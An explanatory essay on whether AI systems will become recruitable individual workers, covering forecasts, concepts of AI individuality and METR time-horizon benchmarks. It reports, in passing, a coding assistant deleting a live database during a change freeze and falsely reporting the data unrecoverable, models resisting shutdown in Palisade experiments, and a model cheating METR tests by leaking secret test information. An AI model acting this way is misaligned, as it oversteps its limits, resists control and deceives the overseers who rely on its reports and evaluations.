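# Will AI systems become individual minds that people can recruit within twenty years?

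## What the forecast claims

Some forecasters expect that within about twenty years, and perhaps much sooner, people will take on artificial intelligence (AI) systems much as they now take on colleagues. A person would describe a job in ordinary language, the system would do it largely on its own, and anyone who needed more help could take on more copies. Such a system is a recruitable individual intelligence, or AI worker. The forecasters, who include the head of a leading AI company and a former employee of another, expect AI workers to multiply the number of minds working on science and engineering and to bring dangers on the same scale.

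### Two hundred AI workers for a month

Imagine a laboratory of six people who study why some bacteria survive antibiotics. They have ten years of measurements in three incompatible formats, analysis software that only a former student understood, several hundred unread papers, and far more ideas for experiments than they have lab space to run. The director takes on two hundred AI workers for a month and writes their instructions in plain English. Some are to put the data into one format, some to rewrite the software, some to read the papers, and a group of thirty to work out which experiments should come first.

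Her two hundred AI workers all come from one model, a trained network stored as a very large set of numbers on a company's computers. The company can run any number of copies of it. Each running copy, called an instance, has its own task and its own working context, which contains the director's instructions, the files it has opened, and the notes it has made so far. When one instance reads a paper, what it reads doesn't reach the other 199 unless software passes the notes along.

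A model on its own only takes in text and produces text, so it cannot repair ten years of data. To do that, it has to open files, run programs, look at the results and try again. An AI agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools, so that it acts, sees the result and acts again until the task is finished. The harness is the software around the model that supplies the tools, memory and instructions, and it can matter as much as a better model. *Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024) gives two examples from OpenAI's older models. On one set of coding problems, GPT-3.5 with a simple harness beat the newer GPT-4 without one. On a harder set of real software repairs, GPT-4 went from solving about 2 percent to solving between 14 and 23 percent when it ran inside an agent harness called Devin. These scores are long out of date, but differences in harness still explain why people who test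 "the same model" can get very different results.

The company charges the laboratory for inference, which means running the trained model rather than training it. It measures the work in tokens, units of text that are each about three quarters of an English word. Aschenbrenner roughly converts tokens into human labour by assuming that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute and works forty hours a week, which comes to 240,000 tokens a week. Two hundred AI workers at that rate would produce 192 million tokens in four weeks, and the papers and data files they read would add to the total. The real count could be a good deal higher, since an instance need not keep human hours or work at a human pace.

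### Three strengths of the forecast

Forecasters differ on how much of that month's work the director could leave alone.

The weak form of the forecast claims only that AI systems will help with some of the tasks people assign them. A scientist picks out a piece of work, hands it over, checks the result and fits it into the rest. This already happens in software. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that some of the strongest engineers he has met now hand almost all their coding to AI. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), he writes that AI models write most of the code at major AI companies. Amodei has a commercial interest in these claims, but the weak form would hold even if they were heavily exaggerated. If a person must check every piece of work, though, each of the laboratory's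 six scientists will have about thirty-three AI workers to supervise, and most of the output will be left waiting for review.

The middle form, an AI system that can do any job a person does at a computer, is much bolder. Its best-known version is the "drop-in remote worker" of Aschenbrenner, a former member of OpenAI's Superalignment team who released his book-length manuscript in June 2024. He argued that the models of the day already had much of the raw ability a job requires but could not use it. He called the remedy "unhobbling", and for a remote worker it had three parts.

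He began with what he called the onboarding problem. He compared GPT-4 to a clever new employee five minutes after arrival, who has not read the company's documents or met the team but will be useful a month later. He thought a model might become similarly useful if its working context could hold a very large quantity of the company's files and conversations. The second requirement was thinking for longer. A model in 2024 could use a few hundred tokens coherently on a problem, which he equated with a few minutes of human thought; millions of tokens would amount to months. The third was ordinary use of a computer, so that the system could join video calls, write to people, read shared documents and work in the same programs as everyone else. An agent with all three abilities would join a company, message its colleagues and go away for weeks to finish a project.

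Aschenbrenner also argued that an AI worker would spread differently from a tool. Before weaker AI systems can earn anything, somebody has to do the tedious work of changing workflows and building connections. A drop-in worker needs little of that because it uses the arrangements that already exist for people. Integrating the weaker systems might therefore take longer than improving the models, and the economic gain could come as a jump.

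Aschenbrenner forecast that AI would be able to do "all jobs that could be done remotely" by 2027. He allowed that training text might run out, the trends might break, or the world might be left with "merely expert chatbots, rather than expert coworkers". The chapter summary in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2024) calls artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2027 "strikingly plausible", which is softer than the "on course" of the text itself. By AGI he meant a system that could fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. Within two months of the forecast, Kannegieter (2024) objected in *AI Timelines and National Security* that the argument rests on assumptions that need further scrutiny.

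The commentator Daniel Miessler thinks the remote worker may already be here. In *I Think AGI Just Happened*, he gives an 85 percent chance that Claude Tag, a workplace product from Anthropic, has met what he considers the best definition of AGI, because a company can install it and then treat it like a knowledge worker. He had always expected AGI to come from a product rather than a change of model, but he pictured a startup's product and now thinks it may be an integration inside Anthropic's platform. He is right that companies can now easily add an AI system to an office, but this isn't evidence that the system can hold down the job, and the middle form requires both.

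Amodei's is the strong form. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay of October 2024, set out what he means by "powerful AI", and he repeated the definition in full in January 2026. It has six properties:

- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, so that it can prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and build difficult software from scratch.
- It has every interface open to a person who works remotely (text, audio, video, mouse and keyboard, the internet) and uses them with more skill than the most capable humans.
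- It takes on tasks of hours, days or weeks and completes them by itself, as a smart employee would, with questions where something is unclear.
- It has no body beyond the screen, but it can control existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
- The computers that trained it can afterwards run millions of instances of it, at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, although the physical world and other software may hold it back.
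- The instances can each work on something different, or all collaborate as people do, perhaps with some groups specially trained for particular tasks.

Amodei summarizes his list as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". The list describes a kind of system but doesn't cover when, or whether, anyone will build it. His actual forecast is that such a system could well arrive within a few years.

Amodei's January 2026 essay also uses a larger number. It asks the reader to play national security adviser to a major state on the day a literal country of geniuses appears: "Imagine, say, 50 million people", all of them more capable than any Nobel laureate or statesman. This is a thought experiment about danger, and its numbers are loose. One sentence describes AI systems as working hundreds of times faster than people and the country as taking ten cognitive actions for every human one. *Fortune*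 nonetheless presented the 50 million figure as a prediction. The headline over the report by Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *‘Country of geniuses in a data center’*, has Amodei saying that every AI cluster will have the brainpower of 50 million Nobel Prize winners, which he did not write. His definition specifies millions of instances, and his forecast should be judged by that figure.

### The older hope of augmentation

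For most of the history of computing, engineers instead pursued augmentation, which means increasing what people can accomplish with machines. The person stayed at the centre of the work.

Douglas Engelbart (1962) states it most plainly in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, a report for the United States Air Force. He wanted to increase a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it and find a solution. He gives the example of an architect at a large screen, working with a computer that Engelbart calls the "clerk". The architect thinks up the layouts himself. The clerk draws the hillside, fetches catalogue information, keeps the architect's lists, and works out that one window will throw glare onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings, but it never proposes a building. Engelbart set out to improve "a trained human being together with his artifacts, language, and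 methodology", which he thought of as a single system.

Engelbart also reached a conclusion that counts against the forecast. He thought intelligence was unlikely to be what limits how effectively a given person thinks, and that better tools and methods could help a great deal. Amodei, by contrast, argues that many more talented, creative researchers could increase the rate of major discoveries in biology tenfold or more, partly because the same few people tend to make them and partly because some came decades later than they could have. Both claims can be true, since Engelbart wrote about one person's effectiveness and Amodei about a whole field's. But on Engelbart's view, the six scientists might do better to spend their money on tools for their own thinking than on two hundred colleagues.

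J. C. R. Licklider's *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960) is closer to the forecasters' view than his reputation as a father of augmentation suggests. He proposed the familiar division of labour, in which people set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, while the machine does the routine work in between. His reason came from tracking his own working hours in 1957, when he found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. In one case he spent several hours on calculations to make six experiments comparable, and then needed only a few seconds to see the answer. He was the only subject, and he admitted that the sample was inadequate.

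Yet Licklider distinguished his symbiosis from machines that merely extend a person, as a crane extends the arm. He wanted to think with a computer as one thinks "with a colleague whose competence supplements your own". He conceded that machines would probably outdo the human brain in most of its functions one day. He saw partnership as an interim stage, which he guessed might last fifteen years, or ten, or five hundred. In his terms, today's forecasters claim that this stage is nearly over.

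Licklider had the human form the hypothesis and the machine do the routine work. Amodei's account of biology shifts these roles. He rejects the picture of AI as a way to analyse data and asks the reader to imagine a "virtual biologist" that does everything biologists do. It invents methods, designs experiments, and either runs them through laboratory robots or tells humans which ones to run, as a principal investigator tells graduate students.

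Interest in augmentation continued in the meantime. The Computing Research Association (CRA), an American body, published a twenty-year *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* that sets goals for 2040 and illustrates them with the lives of individual people, such as Jane, who plays video games and has anxiety and type 1 diabetes. It is also unclear whether office workers want AI colleagues. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, says that many people at the company connect their ChatGPT to Slack, the workplace messaging service, but that their coworkers really dislike it when someone else's ChatGPT asks them for help, even with work they would happily do if the person had asked (quoted in Willison 2026). This is one executive's impression of one company, but it concerns the behaviour Aschenbrenner pictured, an agent that messages the team, and the company's staff should be as used to AI as anyone.

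### Seven premises

The full forecast, in which humanity gains far more minds to put on its problems, comes apart into seven premises.

1. Each AI worker can do a whole job, from the instruction to the finished result, including the parts that nobody thought to write down.
2. It learns the job. After a month in the laboratory it knows which instrument drifts and whose old labels to distrust, and it still knows in the second month.
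3. People can afford to run many AI workers at once.
4. Many achieve more than a few. The thirty assigned to the experiments must produce a better plan than three would have, and not thirty versions of the same plan.
5. Their work turns into solved problems. A good plan for an experiment cures nobody, and the bacteria still have to grow.
6. They do what people ask of them, also when nobody is looking.
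7. All this happens by about 2046.

The three forms of the forecast lean on these premises very unevenly.

| Premise | Help with some tasks | Any job at a computer | Country of geniuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Whole jobs | Not needed | Needed | Needed, beyond the best humans |
| 2. Learning the job | Not needed | Needed for most jobs | Not in Amodei's definition |
| 3. Many, affordably | One cheap instance will do | Must cost less than the employee | Millions of instances |
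| 4. Many beat few | Not needed | Not needed | Needed |
| 5. Solved problems | Not needed | Not needed | Needed for the benefits only |
| 6. Doing what people ask | Helpful, but a person checks | Needed | Needed for the benefits only |
| 7. By about 2046 | Already true in software | Needed | Needed |

The learning row is the hardest to fill in. Aschenbrenner claims that a model can absorb a company's files at the start of each task. If he is right, an AI worker might be able to do many jobs without any lasting memory of its own, unless those jobs depend largely on knowledge that isn't in any file.

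The middle form can come true without much effect on humanity's problems. For example, a firm that replaces its bookkeepers with AI workers saves on wages but does not help cure any disease. The strong form could come true without anybody having recruited the country of geniuses, because none of the six properties Amodei uses to define it concerns obedience. He allows that the geniuses might be anything from "completely pliant and obedient" to strange and alien in their motives, and he puts their intentions first among the things a security adviser should worry about.

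The forecast requires all seven premises to hold. If each had a 90 percent chance and they were independent, the chance of all seven holding would be about 48 percent. They are not independent, though, because an advance that lets a model finish whole jobs would probably also make it a better teammate, and cheaper inference allows both more copies and longer thinking for each. Multiplying seven separate guesses would therefore probably understate the forecast's chances, while judging it by the first premise alone, the one benchmarks come closest to measuring, would probably overstate them.

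## What makes an AI system an individual and not a tool

The laboratory director took on two hundred AI workers, but a sceptic could say that she bought one program and ran it two hundred times. Whether the sceptic is right depends on how we count individuals and on what a system must do before switching it on counts as recruiting it.

### Ways of counting

The philosopher Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, rejects the view that each model is one individual. On that view, the individual in the laboratory is the same one that people talk to in every other conversation with that model. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, summarise his reasons. A model is an abstract function that need not run anywhere, it doesn't change during a conversation, and it behaves so differently from one setting to the next that no single set of beliefs and desires fits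 it.

Counting machines doesn't work either, because a company may process one message of a conversation in New York and the next in Texas, while a single chip handles several conversations at once. Philosophers who write on the question therefore tend to favour the "virtual instance", which is the model running one conversation, on whatever hardware. By this count, the director has two hundred instances. Chalmers prefers a slightly larger unit, the thread, because a service can switch models halfway through a conversation and the user would still say she was talking to the same thing.

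The philosopher Jonathan Birch doubts that even an instance is a single, continuous thing. A language model produces each token in a separate pass, and he argues that only the transcript and the unchanged model connect one pass with the next. Beckmann and Butlin answer that the model also stores intermediate results for every earlier token and uses them to produce each new one. In Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model by current standards, the 101st token draws on 64,000 links to earlier tokens (8 attention heads × 80 layers × 100 earlier tokens), each carrying 128 numbers. This is a good reply to the claim that the connection is thin, but weaker proof of a lasting mind, since software can recompute all those numbers from the transcript and the model. An employer doesn't have to settle the dispute, because she only needs the work to be coherent from beginning to end.

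An instance usually ends with its task, but a colleague keeps coming back to work. The third way of counting is therefore by lasting agents, each with its own memory and role. *Measuring What Persists* (2026) describes one named Ada, which runs on a Claude model that has no memory between sessions. Outside software inserts a fixed statement of identity at every call, loads a document with eleven values, and retrieves relevant notes from earlier sessions. The developers did not alter the model, and they consider the design independent of any particular one. Ada could therefore move to another company's model and keep its name, values and notes. Whether notes are enough for Ada to keep knowing its job is a question about learning, a separate premise of the forecast.

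### What a recruit has to do

The usual distinction between a tool and an agent comes from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, whom Gwern Branwen quotes in the essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Karnofsky defines a tool as a system that calculates which action would best serve some purpose and displays the answer. An agent also carries out the action. Google Maps is a tool because it suggests a route but doesn't drive the car.

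Acting without approval is not enough to make an AI system recruitable. A high-frequency trading program buys and sells all day without anyone's approval, yet nobody could ask it to organise a conference. An AI worker has to take a goal in ordinary language, fill in the steps, ask when it is unsure and report back. The last two requirements are easy to overlook. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) briefly mentions a 2025 incident in which a coding assistant deleted a company's live database during an explicit freeze on changes, then wrongly claimed that nobody could recover the data. The assistant could act on its own, but it failed as a recruit because it didn't ask first and its report was false.

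Five cases show how the two notions come apart.

| Case | Recruitable? | Models | Instances | Lasting agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chess engine | No | 1 | 1 | None |
| A single chatbot answer | Barely | 1 | 1 | None, unless the product keeps a memory |
| A coding agent that works for days | Yes, if it asks and reports | 1 or several | Often many | 1 |
| 1,000 instances on 1,000 unrelated tasks | Yes, each of them | 1 | 1,000 | Up to 1,000 |
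| The same 1,000 on one problem | Yes, perhaps as a team | 1 | 1,000 | 1 if they share memory and role, otherwise up to 1,000 |

Karnofsky gives the chess engine Rybka as one of his examples of a tool. Anyone can turn it into an agent by letting it play the moves it picks, but it still accepts only one kind of goal and has no way to check what its owner wants. A chatbot accepts almost any request and may reply with a question. But when it gives only a single answer, it has few steps to work out on its own, and the person does the rest.

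The coding agent is the awkward case for counting workers. Its user gives one job to what looks like one worker, but the agent may start further instances for parts of the job, some of them on other models, and close them when they finish. The user would be right to say that she has taken on one worker, and the company would be right to say that it ran forty instances. Counting instances matches ordinary usage much better when there are a thousand unrelated tasks, because each task has its own worker.

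Amodei counts instances when he writes of millions of geniuses. The count shows how many jobs can run at once, but it measures labour poorly. An instance may exist for the four seconds an answer takes or for four days, and one working at a hundred times human speed might do as much work as a hundred working at human speed. A forecast of "millions of instances" therefore means little without their running time and speed.

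Counting instances is more seriously misleading when the director wants advice. Her thirty planners come from one model with the same training, so they may all overlook the same flaw in an experiment, and thirty votes for a plan could be little more evidence than one. The number of models is a better guide here. If she wants to know who will remember in the second month which instrument drifts, she should count lasting agents, and there may be none.

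### The group as one intelligence

When a thousand instances work on one problem, there is also a case for counting the whole group as the individual. In *AGIs as collectives*, Ngo (2020) argues that humans took the world from the chimpanzees because millions of them learned from one another, not because any single human was clever enough to do it. From the chimpanzees' perspective, the collective was what mattered. He expects something similar with AI even if a company trains only one general system, because the company will have strong reasons to copy it, and the copies will be more useful if they share the new knowledge they produce.

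Ngo distinguishes a collective of AIs from a single AI with many modules. Training shapes the modules together for one objective, so they fit each other closely but rigidly. The members of a collective start out much alike, but each is generally intelligent, can change roles, and might have large goals of its own, and the group can reorganise itself. Tight integration still has an advantage. Ngo thinks a human with a brain twice as large would be much more intelligent than two ordinary humans working together. A collective of a thousand AIs might therefore be much less intelligent than one mind with a thousand times the capacity of each member.

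He took the word "collective" from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which defines a collective superintelligence as a system of many lesser intellects that together far outperform any collective that exists today. Bostrom's example is a planet so populous that 700,000 people as able as Newton or Einstein are alive at once. This is close to Amodei's country of geniuses, but Bostrom's standard is the system's performance, so a large number of members isn't enough to meet it. Whether groups of AI agents outperform single agents is an empirical question with its own literature.

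Donald Hobson, in a comment on Ngo's post, objected that the boundary between one AI and many may not mark a real division. He proposed cutting every cable between two sets of computers to see whether both sides still pursue something. He also listed nine degrees of likeness between AI systems, from copies that match bit for bit, through those that share a memory or a network, to systems with different architectures. On that scale, "same individual" is a matter of degree. The cable test is still useful. Each of the thirty planners would go on planning if somebody cut the links between them, so they were thirty workers in a team. A helper that only converts file formats on request would stop once it was cut off, which makes it a tool.

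Arbel and colleagues, who are lawyers and a philosopher, draw the boundary around goals because they want to know whom to hold responsible. They imagine twins, Anna and Betty, in a world where Anna always gets the blame. If Betty cares nothing for Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty, so the law has to treat them as two individuals. But if each twin is content as long as either of them gets her way, the law has to treat them as one. The same test would apply to a swarm of seventeen copies of an AI agent.

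There is a little evidence on how current systems treat their copies. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments by Palisade Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when the prompt described the machine as hosting their only copy. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that some models are concerned about their copies, but the models might equally have been reacting to a more dramatic prompt.

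### Services without individuals

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Eric Drexler (2019) argues that researchers mistakenly expected advanced AI to be a mind with goals because they modeled it on human decision-makers. He expects AI services instead, which Sotala (2020) defines as systems that deliver bounded results for some task, with bounded resources and in bounded time. In the standard example, a superhuman translator might need to know a great deal of history, chemistry and psychology, but it would still only translate text.

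Drexler argues that such services can lead to general intelligence by automating AI research. AI will gradually automate human tasks, including those of AI research, so developers will have services that build new services. A society that can order any new capability it needs has general intelligence available, even if no single system in it is general or seeks to improve itself. Drexler also separates learning a task from performing it. A fleet of self-driving cars can pool millions of miles of experience a day in a central development process, which then sends improved driving software to the cars, so no car has to learn individually the way a new employee does.

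On this view the director would order a data conversion, a software rewrite, a literature review and an experimental plan, and perhaps a further service to coordinate them, instead of taking on two hundred colleagues. But the coordinating service would support much of the forecasters' case. Drexler's own list of tasks for advanced AI includes interpreting human requests, suggesting implementations and requesting clarifications, and a service that did all this and reported the outcome would meet the standard for a recruit. He doesn't exclude agents either, since he treats them as one class of product among others. His argument is therefore much stronger against the claim that AI systems will be individuals than against the claim that people will be able to recruit them. If he is right, humanity could get the extra problem-solving without any extra minds.

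Daniel Dennett objected to wanting AI colleagues at all. "We're making tools, not colleagues," he wrote in *Will AI Achieve Consciousness?* (2019), and he wanted law and politics to defend the difference. He argued that the world already has plenty of conscious agents, that tools have no rights and no feelings to hurt, and that a humanlike manner tempts people to trust a system more than they should.

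Dennett once challenged students in a seminar at Tufts University to specify a robot that could sign a binding contract on its own behalf. He thought this was difficult because a robot has too little to lose. Locking it up would barely inconvenience it, and dismantling it would not kill it as long as someone kept a copy of its software and memories. Employment depends on credible promises, and a promise isn't credible if whoever makes it cannot suffer for breaking it. Running a thousand instances of one model makes the problem worse, since nobody can say which of them made the promise.

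Arbel and colleagues propose a way round this: the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AI systems run. It would have its own property and a secure digital certificate for every official act. A court could then fine the A-corp, and the AI systems in charge would have reason to care because they need its money and computing power for their goals. This answers Dennett without appealing to consciousness. It is only a proposal, though, and it relies partly on badly run A-corps going bankrupt, which may happen after they have done harm.

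Dennett's description of AI has become outdated faster than his advice. In 2019 he could write that AI systems were not agents at all, and his reference point was IBM's quiz-playing system Watson.

### The pressure towards agents

Branwen argues that a world in which AI systems are only tools would not last, because customers want results. People ask for advice on a route because they want to reach their destination. Human approval also takes time. If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading decision, even an infinitely fast program can only double the overall speed, and the firm that removes the person wins. Branwen's best example is "advanced chess", in which people play with computer help. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the machine to catch blunders. Later, they mostly picked among the machine's suggestions. By Branwen's account, from around 2007 human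 mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick, increasingly decided games, and people limited themselves to preparing openings.

Branwen adds that agents will be more intelligent than tools as well as quicker, because a system that can choose which data to learn from, how long to think and what to look up will learn more from the same effort. An agent can also behave as a tool by holding back from acting, so the best agent should never be worse than the best tool. Branwen concedes that this holds only if the agent has learned when to hold back. A hospital that has to pay for the mistakes may still prefer the tool. Branwen also allows that regulation and fear of rare disasters could slow agents down. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the advocacy site If Anyone Builds It, argues that the laboratories are trying to build agents because it makes business sense and users want them.

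Products from 2025 and 2026 support Branwen's view of agency. Arbel and colleagues describe coding agents that plan, gather information, try things, adjust when they hit obstacles and delegate parts of the job to subagents. Users can inspect every step, but Arbel and colleagues write that most software engineers let the system run and intervene only if they dislike the result. Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, can direct a swarm of up to 100 subagents, according to its developer.

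Drexler's prediction has held up better than one might expect. He was wrong to picture combinations of specialised systems, since a single general model now translates, writes code and searches the web. But companies still sell all this as a service, most instances last no longer than their task, and developers add a lasting identity such as Ada's in the harness. The commercial pressure that Branwen describes explains why people can increasingly hand over whole goals to AI systems. It gives companies much less reason to build individuals, except where a customer needs the same worker to come back and remember the job.

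## Whether one AI system can do a whole job

Suppose the laboratory director gives one AI worker the analysis software that only a former student understood and tells it to "sort this out". A skilled programmer might need two weeks. She would read the code, find that two scripts contradict each other, ask someone which results the published papers relied on, break something on the fourth day, then notice and fix it on the fifth.

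A job like this requires skills that answering questions doesn't. The job is long, so what the worker does in the second week has to fit what it decided in the first. The worker has to use ordinary computer programs, many of them designed for a person with a mouse. The instruction is unclear, so it must work out what the director wants or ask her. It will make mistakes, and it has to notice and undo them. It also has to be reliable, because the director saves little time if she must check every line.

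*Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on AI systems that carry out delegated digital work, describes such work by its "persistence" and "openness". Persistence concerns when the worker can consider the job finished. Some work ends at delivery, while other work stays open as colleagues review it, approve it or send it back. Openness is how much the worker has to find out for itself, such as which files matter and what rules apply.

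Most tests of AI agents are at the easy end of both scales, because a test needs a definite task and a definite end. The director's software is at the hard end of both, because nobody can tell the worker in advance which scripts matter, and after the worker delivers new code, six scientists still have to run their old analyses on it and report problems.

### How METR measures the length of a task

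METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the first of these demands, length, with a model's time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced this measure. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the four-step procedure.

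1. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses expert estimates or the times from its own quality checks.
2. The model, running in a harness, attempts each task in six separate runs. For the earlier measurements, Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* gives about eight. Software scores the results, and human reviewers check runs in which the model may have cheated.
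3. METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length.
4. The 50 percent horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. The 80 percent horizon comes from the same curve.

The chance of success is P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b), where t is the time the task takes a human, h is the 50 percent horizon and b is the steepness of the curve. When t equals h, P is one half for any steepness. Because the curve depends on the logarithm of t, going from a one-minute task to a two-minute task changes the odds of success by the same factor as going from five hours to ten. This suits a set of tasks that range from seconds to many hours.

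The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has to be one coherent piece of work. METR treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could divide them up. A typical long task is to debug a complex system where each repair reveals a new fault that only someone who remembers the previous attempts can understand.

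The time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete, not how long it can run unattended, as people often assume. Agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. A two-hour horizon also doesn't cover what an experienced employee does in two hours. The professionals METR timed started each task without any background, as a new hire or freelancer would, and METR thinks their times probably overstate how long an expert would need.

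### From minutes to a working week

METR (2026), in *Time Horizon 1.1*, re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models on an enlarged set of 228 tasks. The first six rows below come from that release, and the figure for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
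| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 h | 32 min to 1 h 46 min |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1 h 41 min | 58 min to 2 h 50 min |
| o3 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 h | 5 to 66 h |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | At least 16 h | Beyond the reliable range |

The rise is far too large to be noise, but any single recent value is weak evidence. David Rein of METR, whom Lee quotes, wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." To measure a model's ability, METR needs both tasks that the model can do and tasks that it can't. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so few were left that could show the limit of its ability.

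METR had also measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks that should take a person eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest. The choice of tasks also affects the measured horizon. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 18 minutes on the older set of tasks and 55 percent longer on the new one, although the model was the same. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, and the correction lowered recent values by up to a fifth. When it added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

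METR (2026) reports that the result of its pre-release evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol depends heavily on how it detects and treats cheating. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected rate of cheating of any public model METR had run on its standard harness. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

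No way of scoring such runs is obviously right. Counting them as successes lengthens the horizon with every trick the model finds, while counting them as failures may mark down a model that could have done the task without tricks. METR discloses that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the summary before publication.

METR released harder tests in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) fairly describe the situation in their title, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and add that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Citing a report in *The Information*, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. This is the newest value and the most favourable to the forecast, but it is second-hand and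 comes from a changed set of tasks, so it doesn't simply extend the table.

### What a 12-hour horizon would mean for an employer

An AI system with a 12-hour horizon fails at half of the tasks of that length. An employer would want to know how long tasks can be if the system must succeed at 80% or 99% of them.

The simplest assumption is that a ruinous mistake is equally likely in every hour of work. If a worker's horizon, h, is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, its chance of success at a task of length t is then 0.5^(t/h). The longest task it can do with 80 percent reliability is log 0.8 / log 0.5 = 0.32 of its horizon. For 99 percent, the fraction is 0.0145. A worker with a 12-hour horizon could thus take on tasks of about 3.9 hours at 80 percent reliability, and of about 10 minutes at 99 percent.

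Measured models do worse on short tasks than the constant rate would predict. On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 percent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of 27 minutes. That is a ratio of 0.09, while the constant rate would give 0.32, or an 80 percent horizon of about an hour and a half. GPT-5's ratio is 0.18, also below 0.32. A forum comment in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) relays METR's figures for it, 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes.

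The mismatch implies that the models can't do some short tasks and can easily do some long ones, rather than failing at random as the hours pass. METR's data on GPT-5 fit this explanation. On tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded in every run on about a third, failed in every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, which are the only tasks where running it again would help.

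The same pattern makes success on long tasks look more likely than a constant failure rate would suggest. At four times its horizon, a worker with a constant failure rate succeeds about 6 percent of the time. The curve through Claude Opus 4.5's two values, which has a steepness b of about 0.58, gives 31 percent. An employer who can easily recognise a good result might accept those odds on a 19-hour task, because she can throw away the failures.

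Extending that curve to 99 percent reliability gives a horizon of about 7 seconds, while the constant rate gives about 4 minutes. Neither number deserves much trust, and the gap between them shows how little an employer who needs near certainty can learn from a 50 percent horizon. METR doesn't publish a 99 percent horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, all very short, and broken tasks would strongly affect the results. If one task in a hundred had a faulty answer key, a perfect worker would score 99 percent.

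An AI worker is much more useful to the laboratory if the director can tell beforehand which tasks it will get right. If she knows that it always manages file conversions and always fumbles the old statistics scripts, she can delegate the conversions and keep the scripts. Otherwise, she has to check the short jobs too.

### Tests closer to paid work

Other tests use work that people are paid to do. The simplest is the Remote Labor Index, which Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety released in October 2025. It consists of 240 real freelance projects that clients had already paid humans to do, in fields such as design, architecture, video and data analysis. An AI agent receives the same brief and files, and human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work. The best agent in the first round, Manus, produced acceptable work for 2.5 percent of the projects.

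The score is a year old, and those agents are several generations behind GPT-6 Astra, so we can't infer from it what today's systems would earn. The test's design is still one of the best for this question because a project that a client would send back gets no partial credit.

TheAgentCompany, a benchmark built in 2024 by a team led from Carnegie Mellon University, tests whether AI agents can do an employee's work inside an organisation. It simulates a small software firm with websites, documents and a chat system, and some of its 175 tasks require the agent to get information from simulated colleagues. The best agent initially completed 24 percent of the tasks. A stronger model, also from the previous generation of systems, later completed about 30 percent. The simulated colleagues are language models, which probably respond more patiently than real colleagues would.

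The first version of GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work, used tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals in each field compared an AI system's document, spreadsheet or presentation with one by a human expert, without knowing which was which. In the first results, from September 2025, they rated the best model's work as good as or better than the expert's in just under half of the comparisons. But each task came with a clear brief and the necessary files, and the professionals judged one finished product. GDPval therefore didn't test whether a model could work out what somebody needs, which is also part of a job.

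OpenAI has since built an internal successor, GDPval v2, from longer projects in consulting, finance and design. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, scored 6.2 percentage points above GPT-6 Astra on it, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). The gain suggests progress from one model to the next, but it doesn't show how either compares with a person.

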